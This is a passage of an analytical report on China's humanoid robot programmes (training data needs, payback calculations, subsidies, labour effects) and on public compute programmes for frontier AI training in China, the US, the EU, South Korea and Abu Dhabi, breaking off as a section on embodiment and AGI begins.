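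Cheap consumer models may soon make up most of the total. PrimeBOT sells personal robots from 19,999 yuan. In Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, the company reports that it went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks, in late October and early November. If MIIT counts such machines, a few companies like PrimeBOT could supply much of the 60,000 units needed in the second half of the year to meet the forecast, though hardly any of those robots would be useful in a factory.

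None of these totals separates robots that do paid work from those in laboratories, training grounds and showrooms. MERICS lists training centres, research laboratories, logistics and manufacturing as the main users in 2025, and describes most industrial use as small trials at a single point in a plant. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by late September. Its best-known factory deployment began with an eight-hour live broadcast from a tablet production line in Nanchang, and an executive told Economic Information Daily that deployment of that model would grow to 100 units in the third quarter. The company surely has other industrial customers, but 100 robots is only 0.5% of the number it had built.

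Local targets for robots in service are more modest than those for production. Shanghai aims to have 8,000 humanoids on its production lines by 2028, according to City News Service. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that Chinese factories already have about 2 million industrial robots. Robot arms will remain far more common than humanoids in Chinese factories for several years.

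### The data shortage, and what it would cost to end it

Robot developers have nothing like the internet's supply of text to draw on. CAICT puts the need at about ten million hours of recordings and the world's supply of good recordings at between several hundred thousand and one million hours. The estimate starts from a model with 55 billion parameters, which by a rule for language models would need about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data, here small pieces of recorded movement. A robot that makes eight control steps a second, with three tokens each, for two useful hours a day and 300 days a year, produces

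8 × 3 × 3,600 × 2 × 300 ≈ 52 million tokens a year.

It would take about 21,200 such robots to produce 1.1 trillion tokens in one year, and together they would record 12.7 million hours.

The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the model. The calculation assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, most current vision-language-action models, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, would need only 0.7 to 1.6 million hours of data, close to what already exists. Ten million hours would be needed only for a much larger model, which nobody has yet shown to be necessary. There is some evidence that more data help. The American company Generalist AI trained a model on over 500,000 hours and reports 99 percent success at tasks such as folding shirts and boxes, but it measured this itself, on a short list of tasks.

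CAICT cites a cost of about 275 yuan per usable hour of teleoperation at a large site, and several thousand yuan at a small one. At the lower rate, 12.7 million hours would cost about 3.5 billion yuan. AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The strongest economic reason for public training grounds is that a national government could easily afford this and a start-up could not.

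Capacity is no longer the main obstacle. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum* reports that one robot in Shijingshan can record about four hours of data a day. At that rate, a site with 100 robots running 300 days a year would produce 120,000 hours, and in a year about a hundred such sites would cover the ten million hours needed. Real output is much lower. The director of a Beijing training base with over 150 robots says in Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026) that it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside partners. The same article cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that the world has less than 5 percent of the ten million hours.

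Many recordings are also hard to reuse. The Beijing base's RoboMIND dataset has been downloaded 20 million times. According to CAICT, researchers at Alibaba checked whether the commands in open datasets matched the movements that followed, and 81 percent of RoboMIND's recordings from one type of arm failed. A model trained on such data would learn to connect commands with the wrong movements. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) adds that early training grounds repeated each other's scenes and recorded in formats that other sites could not use. More than 70 sites were already open when China's National Data Administration announced in September 2026 that it would develop common standards. It did so after seven companies had asked for them, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *China’s data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026).

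Halls full of humanoids may also prove an expensive way to collect data. A worker can instead wear a head camera or hold a gripper fitted with sensors, equipment that costs tens of thousands of yuan, much less than a humanoid. The American firm Sunday Robotics has given sensor gloves to more than 2,000 people, who have recorded about ten million household tasks. CAICT objects that casual workers move inconsistently and misunderstand tasks, and that data from a human hand must be converted before a robot can use them. Developers now often use human recordings to teach general skills and a smaller amount of robot data to fit the model to a particular machine. If this continues to work, China will need fewer robot halls than it has built.

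### When a humanoid pays for itself

The simplest payback calculation divides what the buyer pays by the wages saved each year:

T = P × (1 − s) / (e × n × W − m).

P is the robot's price, s the share of it the state pays, e the robot's speed compared with a person's, n the number of shifts it works, W the yearly cost of a worker and m the robot's yearly running cost. MERICS cites a calculation that uses 80,000 yuan for W. A price of 400,000 yuan is the middle of the range for Chinese humanoids. The running cost of 20,000 yuan in the last row is an illustrative assumption.

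| Case | Without subsidy | With a 30% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, one shift, no running cost | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Half speed, one shift, no running cost | 10 years | 7 years |
| Half speed, two shifts, no running cost | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Half speed, one shift, 20,000 yuan a year to run | 20 years | 14 years |

UBTech's founder rates humanoids in factories at half speed. At that speed, a buyer who receives the subsidy needs seven years to recover the purchase price. A factory that wants its money back in two years, as in the MERICS calculation, could pay only 80,000 yuan for the robot, or about 114,000 with the subsidy. Either doubling the robot's speed or adding a second shift would shorten the payback more than the subsidy does. The total cost to the country stays the same, because taxpayers cover the 120,000 yuan that the buyer saves. The subsidy figures assume the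 maximum rate of 30 percent, which is not the usual rate.

The formula leaves out interest, the cost of adapting the workplace and the cost of a technician to free a robot that gets stuck. It also assumes that the robot stays in use for the whole payback period, which is doubtful when the next version may be twice as good. But it gives no value to avoiding injuries either, and a company might reasonably accept a long payback for a job like the high-voltage testing in the battery factory.

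Prices are falling, too. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, 740 million dollars for nearly 25,000 robots, work out to about 200,000 yuan per robot. Part of the fall comes from small, cheap models, so prices for humanoids that can do factory work have probably fallen less.

### A missing market, or a market for display

Supporters of the programmes point to a real deadlock. Factories won't buy a robot that works at half speed, and the robot won't get faster without data from factories. The state goes first because no single company has enough reason to. The first customer bears the losses, while later customers and rival makers who copy the solution share the benefits. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, told Economic Information Daily that the June campaign would quickly bring in orders, including for Chinese makers of motors, gears and sensors, and that the data would improve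 the models over the medium term. Robot makers can be profitable. Unitree, the second-largest, made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Global Times reports.

Critics say public money is supporting many companies that do the same thing. China has about 150 humanoid makers and more than 400 models. Of the 19,100 humanoids counted for the first half of 2026, AgiBot and Unitree account for about 14,300. Foreign makers have a small share, which leaves about 4,200 for all other Chinese makers, or around 30 each over the six months. At that volume a company can hardly spread its fixed costs or learn much from production. MERICS describes a price war among firms that are running down their cash, which it connects with "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody profits.

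The same duplication appears in the training grounds. CAICT found that 44 percent of those covering several industries combine factory, home and shop scenes. It explains that local governments use training grounds to attract robot companies. That makes sense for a mayor even if the next city already has the same scenes. *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (MIIT Department of Science and Technology, 2026) presents shared sites in real workplaces as a remedy for duplicate construction. The notice itself tells provinces and enterprises to avoid crowding into the same types of use, but it also gives each of them a quota.

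ChinaTechNews.com cites a survey in which only 23 percent of Chinese companies were satisfied with the robots on offer. In Global Times, the researcher Wang Peng says that the industry's growth relied at first on demonstration orders and policy-backed pilots and has now moved on to genuine commercial use, but he gives no figures for either. Trade fairs and theme parks are a legitimate market for robots that perform scripted dances, but these dances produce little data on practical tasks such as plugging in a cable.

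Research on earlier Chinese programmes gives each side some support. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studied companies that sold facial recognition to Chinese police forces, using a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Some police forces had many surveillance cameras and could give a supplier a great deal of video, while others had few. The article compared how firms' software output changed after their first contract, and found that firms with data-rich customers went on to develop significantly more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones. Both groups had won a government contract, so money and prestige alone can't easily explain the difference. *AI-tocracy*, a related article by the same economists and Andrew Kao, found that facial recognition firms produced about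 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a police contract than before.

This supports the idea that a public customer can help a young AI industry by providing data. The comparison with robots is imperfect. Police cameras were already recording, so the extra data cost almost nothing, while each hour of robot data costs money. A face also looks much the same to every camera, but data from one robot hand may not suit another. Robot makers are likely to benefit in this way where their robots do real work and they are allowed to keep the recordings. The June notice leaves ownership of the results to each consortium's contract.

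Subsidies have a poorer record. *Picking Winners?*, a 2022 working paper by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, examined direct subsidies to companies listed on the Chinese stock market from 2007 to 2018. It found that the money tended to go to less productive firms, and that firms that received it had slower productivity growth afterwards. Subsidies labelled as support for research or new equipment did no better, though employment rose with the subsidies. The study compares firms statistically and has no natural experiment, so part of the result may arise because officials help companies already in trouble. It also covers large listed firms, whereas many robot makers are young and private. Still, its findings do not support the belief that Chinese officials can tell in advance which firms will become productive.

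The form of the subsidy seems to matter. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur modelled China's shipbuilding programme of the 2000s. They estimate that it more than doubled the number of new shipyards and raised China's world market share by over 40 percent. Support for production and investment could be defended if the aim was market share, but support for new entrants was largely wasted because it attracted inefficient yards and left much capacity idle. The humanoid robot industry already has plenty of entrants, with about 150 makers.

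These studies support public purchases that give the maker usable data and that end if the robot fails its test. They are evidence against grants for founding another robot company or opening another training ground with the same scenes. China uses both purchases and grants, often in the same city. MERICS points out that the electric car industry followed a similar course, in which many state-backed firms competed, learned to build cheap cars and became strong exporters. Robot makers could do the same, but humanoids can't yet do a worker's job at a worker's speed, whereas electric cars could do everything customers expected of a car long before they were cheap.

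### Labour shortages and the fear of job losses

China's government justifies robots partly by the country's shrinking workforce, and it prefers to present them as taking over work that people avoid. In a 2026 call for projects, Chongqing's Commission of Economy and Information Technology asks for uses in "dangerous, dirty and demanding" jobs and in services such as elderly care. Starting with work that people avoid is politically safe for officials, since few people object to a robot in a mine or a high-voltage plant.

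The training grounds follow a different order. CAICT found that 86 percent of them include factory scenes, while only about 25 percent include emergency or other hazardous work. Nearly 40 percent of the known factory tasks involve moving or sorting goods. The institute explains that a factory is orderly, its tasks have clear limits and a customer will pay for them, whereas a collapsed building or a mine is expensive to imitate and risky to record in. As a result, robots are learning ordinary factory jobs before dangerous ones.

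These are jobs that many of China's nearly 300 million migrant workers do, often with little social insurance. Youth unemployment is around 17 percent, so some people can struggle to find work even when labour is short overall. MERICS mentions estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of manufacturing jobs, but these describe what machines might one day be able to do and are a poor guide to the next few years. If all 100,000 humanoids expected for 2026 worked one shift a day at half human speed, they would do the work of 50,000 people.

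Conventional robots give a better idea of the effects on workers. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang linked Chinese household surveys to the spread of industrial robots in each region's industries. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, employment was about 7.5 percent lower and hourly pay about 9 percent lower. Those who kept their jobs worked longer hours. Less educated workers lost the most. A humanoid that reaches human speed would compete for many of the same jobs, and for some that a fixed arm cannot do.

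New jobs are also appearing, though few so far. A training centre in Wuhan employs 40 people, on average just over 20 years old, to guide robots and record their movements, according to Global Times' *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). The robots will need fewer trainers if the training succeeds.

The planning commission wrote in August 2025 that AI should empower workers, not replace them, and the Five-Year Plan shows some concern about job losses. The notice for the June campaign provides for training robot specialists and calls on users to report success rates, efficiency gains, safety and economic viability, but not what happened to the people who did the job before. A state enterprise can therefore report a successful deployment whether it moved those workers to safer posts or dismissed them.

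## How do state compute programmes affect the training of frontier models?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of fast chips working on the same task for months. A government can build such a cluster, pay for time on one, or provide the land and electricity for a company to build its own. Governments also fund a different kind of programme, which gives many smaller users some computing time.

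### What one training run takes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The chips reach about 40 percent of that in practice because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. The example cluster would take 145 days to do that much computation. Leading developers rarely publish such figures, and their newer models have probably used more.

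The total falls quickly under conditions that are common in public programmes:

| Conditions | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| One cluster, one user | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| One cluster, half the time for other users | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Same electricity, but chips with 10 to 30 percent as much compute per watt | 0.3 to 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Twenty linked sites at 20 percent utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Twenty separate sites, each training its own model | 0.16 × 10²⁶ per model |
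| Twenty linked sites at 20 percent, chips at 30 percent, half the time | 0.23 × 10²⁶ |

The 10 to 30 percent range is a Goldman Sachs estimate for Chinese chips compared with imported ones, cited in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. The 20 percent utilisation figure is an assumption. The last row is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Training methods have since improved, so a developer could now make a much better model with the same compute, but a competitor with the whole cluster would have 13 times as much compute.

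Splitting a training run between distant computing centres can slow it down, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the results amount to two terabytes, which take 40 seconds to send over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. The calculation itself may take only about five seconds. Developers can reduce the delay by laying more fibre, compressing the results or exchanging them less often. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, but it controlled the chips, the buildings and the network. A group of public computing centres rarely has a single operator in control of all three.

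### China's computing network

China began its "East Data, West Computing" programme in 2022 to move data centres from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap renewable power. The programme now has eight national hubs and ten clusters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). The national computing network is supposed to let a user in one province run a job on idle chips in another.

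Under the plan CAICT describes, each centre gets an identifier, similar to a web address, which shows its location, chip type and available capacity. The user sends a job to a platform, and scheduling software looks for a centre with suitable free chips. A gateway then translates the request and forwards it. MIIT wants national, regional and industry platforms in place by the end of 2026, and almost all public computing capacity connected under common standards by 2028.

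Much of the monitoring is already in place. By the end of March 2026, the national platform had connected 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity, or about 72 percent (CGTN, 2026). One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the peak rate of one chip in the example. Staff at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen can watch the capacity of the ten clusters on a screen in real time (China Daily, 2026). But connecting a centre to the platform does not give the state control over its chips, which paying customers may already be using. The planning commission says that market forces will play the decisive role in the network (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

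National capacity had grown to 2.45 million PFLOPS by June, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary that cites the National Data Administration. This is nominally more than 24 times the capacity of the example cluster, but it is spread over more than 500 centres, an average of about 4,900 PFLOPS each. At 40 percent utilisation, an average centre would take about five years to perform the example's 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

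Some sites are much larger than the average. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips in China at the end of 2025. A state-backed cluster in Zhengzhou has had 60,000 Chinese-made chips since April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). If each chip had three-tenths of the example chip's speed, the cluster could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That would be enough for a substantial training run, but the cluster serves scientific research, so many groups are likely to share it.

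The network is better suited to inference, the daily use of finished models, than to training. Training now accounts for more than 70 percent of demand, but CAICT expects inference to take over that share in future. Some providers hope to use the network for training too. In China Securities Journal (2026), Fang Lei, whose company sells computing time, says that model developers can buy capacity from two providers and use both sites together over a fast private network. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, is more cautious in the same newspaper, saying that matching jobs to chips is a very complex optimisation problem because each stage of a job needs different amounts of computing and storage.

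Small companies benefit most directly from subsidies for leasing computing power. Local governments and operators offer "computing supermarkets", prepaid packages and vouchers that cover part of the bill. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for such vouchers, according to Lian (2026). At an assumed price of 15 yuan per chip per hour, that would pay for about 380 chips running all year. That would help dozens of start-ups adapt existing models, but it is far too little for even one to train a frontier model.

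The Five-Year Plan promises only feasibility studies for very large clusters, but companies are already building them where local governments offer favourable conditions. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has cheap electricity and is close to Beijing. Its existing and planned data centres total about 12.5 gigawatts, according to 赛格大道, compared with 1.2 gigawatts in operation in 2025. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that one campus there, built by the energy technology company Envision, opened in August 2026 and is due to grow to 2 gigawatts. A site like this is probably worth more to a frontier developer than access to the national network.

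### Idle centres and a shortage of chips

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Many investors had bought chips before they had customers, and some centres were unsuitable for the work that customers wanted. More recent figures are less extreme, but use is still low. CAICT found that users took up 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours on offer in 2025, or 36.8 percent. A research institute of the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30 percent.

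CAICT's figure probably doesn't cover the whole country. The 3.8 billion chip-hours on offer equal about 430,000 chips running all year. China reported 1.59 million PFLOPS of capacity for the end of 2025, and to supply that, each of those chips would have to perform 3.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, several times the speed of the Chinese chips in common use. The figure must therefore leave out much of the capacity, most likely the technology companies' own clusters, which are also the busiest. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any chips in its cloud servers are idle.

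Local officials have reasons to build computing centres that lack customers. According to 赛格大道, their superiors judge them by investment, number of racks and nominal computing power, whereas operators need to sell chip-hours. China had 458 tenders for AI computing centres in 2024, and one county in Shandong planned a centre for 1.5 billion yuan. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, reads the Five-Year Plan's call for "orderly construction" as an attempt by the central government to regain control over where centres are built. But *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties were still outbidding some large cities for data centres in July 2026.

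*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) disputes the idea that China's data centres are empty. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. The firm sells this data, but its count of individual buildings is more informative than a national average. The count measures how much has been built, however, and doesn't by itself show how heavily the chips are used.

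Much of the disagreement comes from the word "idle", which can describe a data-centre hall without chips or chips without work. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. 赛格大道 describes a western computing park that had filled less than 20 percent of a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips. Elsewhere, the chips are installed but too weak for the available work. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the unused capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers.

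The problem continued into November 2026, when Zheng Zheng of the Shanghai computing company STNC told an industry summit that China had both a surplus and a shortage of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Training needs large clusters while inference needs small units, demand peaks at certain hours, and places with cheap power lack customers. The network can help with the last two problems by moving jobs to other places or times, but it can't combine several thousand weak chips in separate halls into one good cluster.

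### Export controls and electricity

The United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that the limits did not cover. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200, an older but fairly powerful chip. A Chinese company's access to such chips depends on US licensing decisions and on whether its own government wants it to buy them.

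The chip shortage has affected even rich companies. Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, only 3 percent more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had wanted to buy chips but for a long time could not get them. Spending recovered to 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026.

Domestic manufacturers can fill only part of the gap. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could make about 2.6 million AI chips in a year on its advanced lines, while demand for Chinese chips is more than 4.2 million. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese chips to make up more than half of shipments in 2026, but finds that they require two to four times as much capital for the same compute. A state fund that insists on domestic chips therefore gets a quarter to half as much compute for its money, though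 it also gives Chinese chipmakers the orders they need to improve.

Abundant electricity makes up for some of this, because it lets developers use less efficient chips, provided that enough of them can be manufactured. If each chip in the example cluster needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the cluster needs 150 megawatts. At 10 to 30 percent of the compute per watt, a cluster of Chinese chips would need 500 to 1,500 megawatts for the same work. This would overload the grid in many places, but the campus in Ulanqab is planned for more. China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and consumption in the eight hubs has been growing by almost 40 percent a year, according to the National Energy Administration.

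Schaefer argues that the controls have pushed China to get more out of the hardware it already has. She thinks the government can do little more to speed up chip development but can do a lot to reduce wasted capacity. She cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Many state enterprises and agencies run their own small data centres, which compete with the large cloud companies for scarce chips. Moving these users to the cloud would free some chips for other work, although older chips are of little use for frontier training.

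Chinese companies can also rent or build computing capacity abroad. According to 赛格大道, planned investment in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor totals $49 billion, about a third of it with Chinese backing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than $2.1 billion. Chinese developers can use chips there without importing them, but their access depends on Malaysian and American rules, and China's national network has no authority over those chips.

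### American land and scientific computing

The United States helps frontier developers mainly by making it easier for companies to build data centres. A July 2025 executive order on permits directs federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order helps most with projects that use federal land or need a federal permit, because many projects on private land depend more on state and local permits and on the electricity company.

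The US Department of Energy is offering its own land for AI data centres. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and picked four of them in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A company leases the site, builds the data centre and its power supply, and can then rent the capacity to AI developers. No public authority has to pay for the chips or decide which models to train.

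Progress has been slow compared with the construction of private clusters. A year after the sites were chosen, the NNSA, which manages the department's nuclear weapons, selected the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The proposed one-gigawatt data centre would have about two gigawatts of its own generation, at first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. The lease is not final, and the project still needs permits and safety and security evaluations. At Paducah, NextEra Energy plans two gigawatts of gas-fired power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. Under the assumption used above, one gigawatt would supply more than 600,000 chips, so even one completed site could host a frontier run.

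Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the Department of Energy combines supercomputers, data and AI models at its national laboratories to help scientists speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biology. Researchers sent in more than 5,000 proposals in the first year, and the department started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

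Lux at Oak Ridge, the first machine built for the Genesis Mission, is now open to scientific users, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. It has just over 4,000 chips from AMD, which paid part of the cost. OLCF, which operates Lux, gives the machine's peak as 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, for training with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, one user with the whole machine could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. But the mission gets only half of Lux's time, which many projects have to share. That half would provide about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period, a tenth of the example run.

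Companies and public bodies can buy time from the other half, although AMD uses some of it for its own development. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each node has eight chips, so a customer could use 3,200 chips for 18 days and perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to train a serious model, but the minimum purchase would cost 2.8 million dollars at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, which a small firm may not be able to afford.

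Lux ranked 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, but the list is a poor guide to AI training. It ranks machines by a scientific calculation with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than those used to train models. In June a Chinese machine called LineShine came first, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That ranking proves that China can build a very powerful scientific computer, but it is weak evidence of how fast LineShine could train a language model.

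Two larger machines, Equinox and Solstice, are planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reports that Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and was due in the first half of 2026, while Solstice is to have 100,000 and had no completion date. The laboratory's page, ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, describes both as still in development and deployment. Blackwell chips are roughly twice as fast as the example chip, so Solstice could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if one project had all of it, which is more than the estimate for Grok 4. The government would have to set aside hundreds of scientific projects for three months to do this, and it has announced no such plan.

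Funding also limits the Genesis Mission. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that it started by redirecting existing resources, without additional funding. About 15 agencies have since committed more than 5 billion dollars, and companies have promised 2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for 1.2 billion dollars for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about 468 million for work related to the mission in fiscal year 2027. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says it could achieve more with more money.

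### Gigafactories the EU has yet to choose

The European Union and participating countries are using public money to commit in advance to buying computing time at AI gigafactories, which consortia of companies and investors build and operate. They pass this time on to researchers, public bodies and companies. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public buyers as an "anchor customer", whose commitment should make it easier for a consortium to borrow the rest of the money it needs. The operator can sell its remaining capacity to other customers, perhaps including a European frontier developer.

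The EU now wants up to seven AI gigafactories, two more than it envisaged in 2025. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, it will pay up to 500 million euros each for four of them and up to one billion each for three larger ones, or up to 5 billion in total. Member states are expected to provide about as much again, and the EU hopes private investors will add more than 20 billion. Most of the public money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

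None of the gigafactories exists yet. One of the two deadlines for bids is 3 December 2026. In November 2026 the EU moved the other to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Operations are to begin within 18 months of selection, so the first sites are unlikely to open before the middle of 2028. By then a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would have been among the largest in the world when the EU announced its plan, may be fairly ordinary for a frontier developer.

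Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of Europe's AI factories, the existing public centres for AI work. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000, so the minimum would be roughly 72,000 to 96,000 if the EU uses JUPITER as its yardstick. A consortium may spread its gigafactory over several sites and countries, which makes it easier to find enough power and satisfy more governments, but harder to use all the processors for one training run.

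Access to the computing capacity is disputed. EAIF (2026), an association of European AI companies, asked in March that it be reserved for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and researchers. It particularly objected to letting large American cloud companies use computing time bought with European public money. The hardware will probably be American, because the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. If the EU divides the publicly funded time among many small users, it will widen access but leave less for any developer that wants to train a frontier model.

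EuroHPC JU has already deployed 12 public supercomputers in Europe and is setting up 19 AI factories, which offer free support to start-ups and small companies. For a firm that needs a few hundred chips for a month, these systems are more useful today than a gigafactory planned for 2028.

### South Korea and Abu Dhabi

South Korea wants a national AI computing centre run jointly by the state and private companies. Two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders, partly because the state wanted a majority stake, so the government reduced its share and relaxed other terms. A consortium led by Samsung SDS then applied to build the centre in Haenam, in the south-west. The plan was for 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. Even 50,000 chips would be only half as many as in the example cluster, and universities and start-ups are to share them with larger companies.

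In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, enough to power the example cluster, in 2026. Unlike the Korean centre, this project is intended specifically for a frontier developer. It needs American permission to import its chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors.

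### How much difference public compute makes

There is little evidence so far that publicly funded computing time has advanced frontier models. The public machines now in operation are too small, too slow or shared among too many projects to train them. Solstice and the gigafactories could be large enough, but none is finished and all are intended for many users. Governments have more influence through decisions about private clusters. A lease at Savannah River, a grid connection in Ulanqab or an export licence for Abu Dhabi can determine where a company trains its next model, even if the state pays for none of the chips. American export controls have probably affected frontier training in China more than any computing subsidy has.

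Chinese developers nevertheless continue to release strong models. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as recent examples. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 is an earlier example of a strong model trained on limited hardware. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the example run. Efficient methods can partly replace compute, but companies with large clusters can also adopt these methods once they are published.

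Private spending is far larger than public spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026". That is about 14 billion dollars a week, more than the 10 billion euros of public money that the EU and its members will spend on the gigafactories over several years. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the four companies' investment also covers ordinary cloud services and warehouses, and only some of their AI chips train frontier models. But even a tenth of the 725 billion dollars would be more than 14 times what the agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

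Private companies also dominate in China. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu may invest about 100 billion dollars in 2026, up from about 35 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis figures published in UDN. Together with Huawei, they will have about 13.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China by the end of the year, more than half of the 24 gigawatts SemiAnalysis counted. A Tencent manager estimates in Yicai Global that rented computing power makes up only about 5 percent of China's total supply, though he expects its share to reach 30 percent within three years. Public support for leasing therefore affects a small part of the market for now.

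The case for public compute is strongest for users who could not otherwise afford it. If the 297 Genesis projects divided their half of Lux's yearly time equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours, or 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A university group could use that to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. This would be about a thousandth of the example run's compute, but few university departments could pay for it themselves.

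## Does backing robots change the route to more general AI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Most large American developers hope to reach it by training ever larger models in data centres. Several leading Chinese scientists believe that an AI also has to act in the physical world to reach AGI. Public money for robots and training grounds pays for better robots either way, but it speeds up AGI only if these scientists are right.

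### The case for a body

The best-known Chinese advocate of embodiment is Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began working on AI in 1978, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024). As Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer summarise his argument, language models are a crucial foundation because they can understand and produce language. But people also learn by acting and seeing what happens, and Zhang thinks an AI that cannot do this will never have the full range of human abilities.

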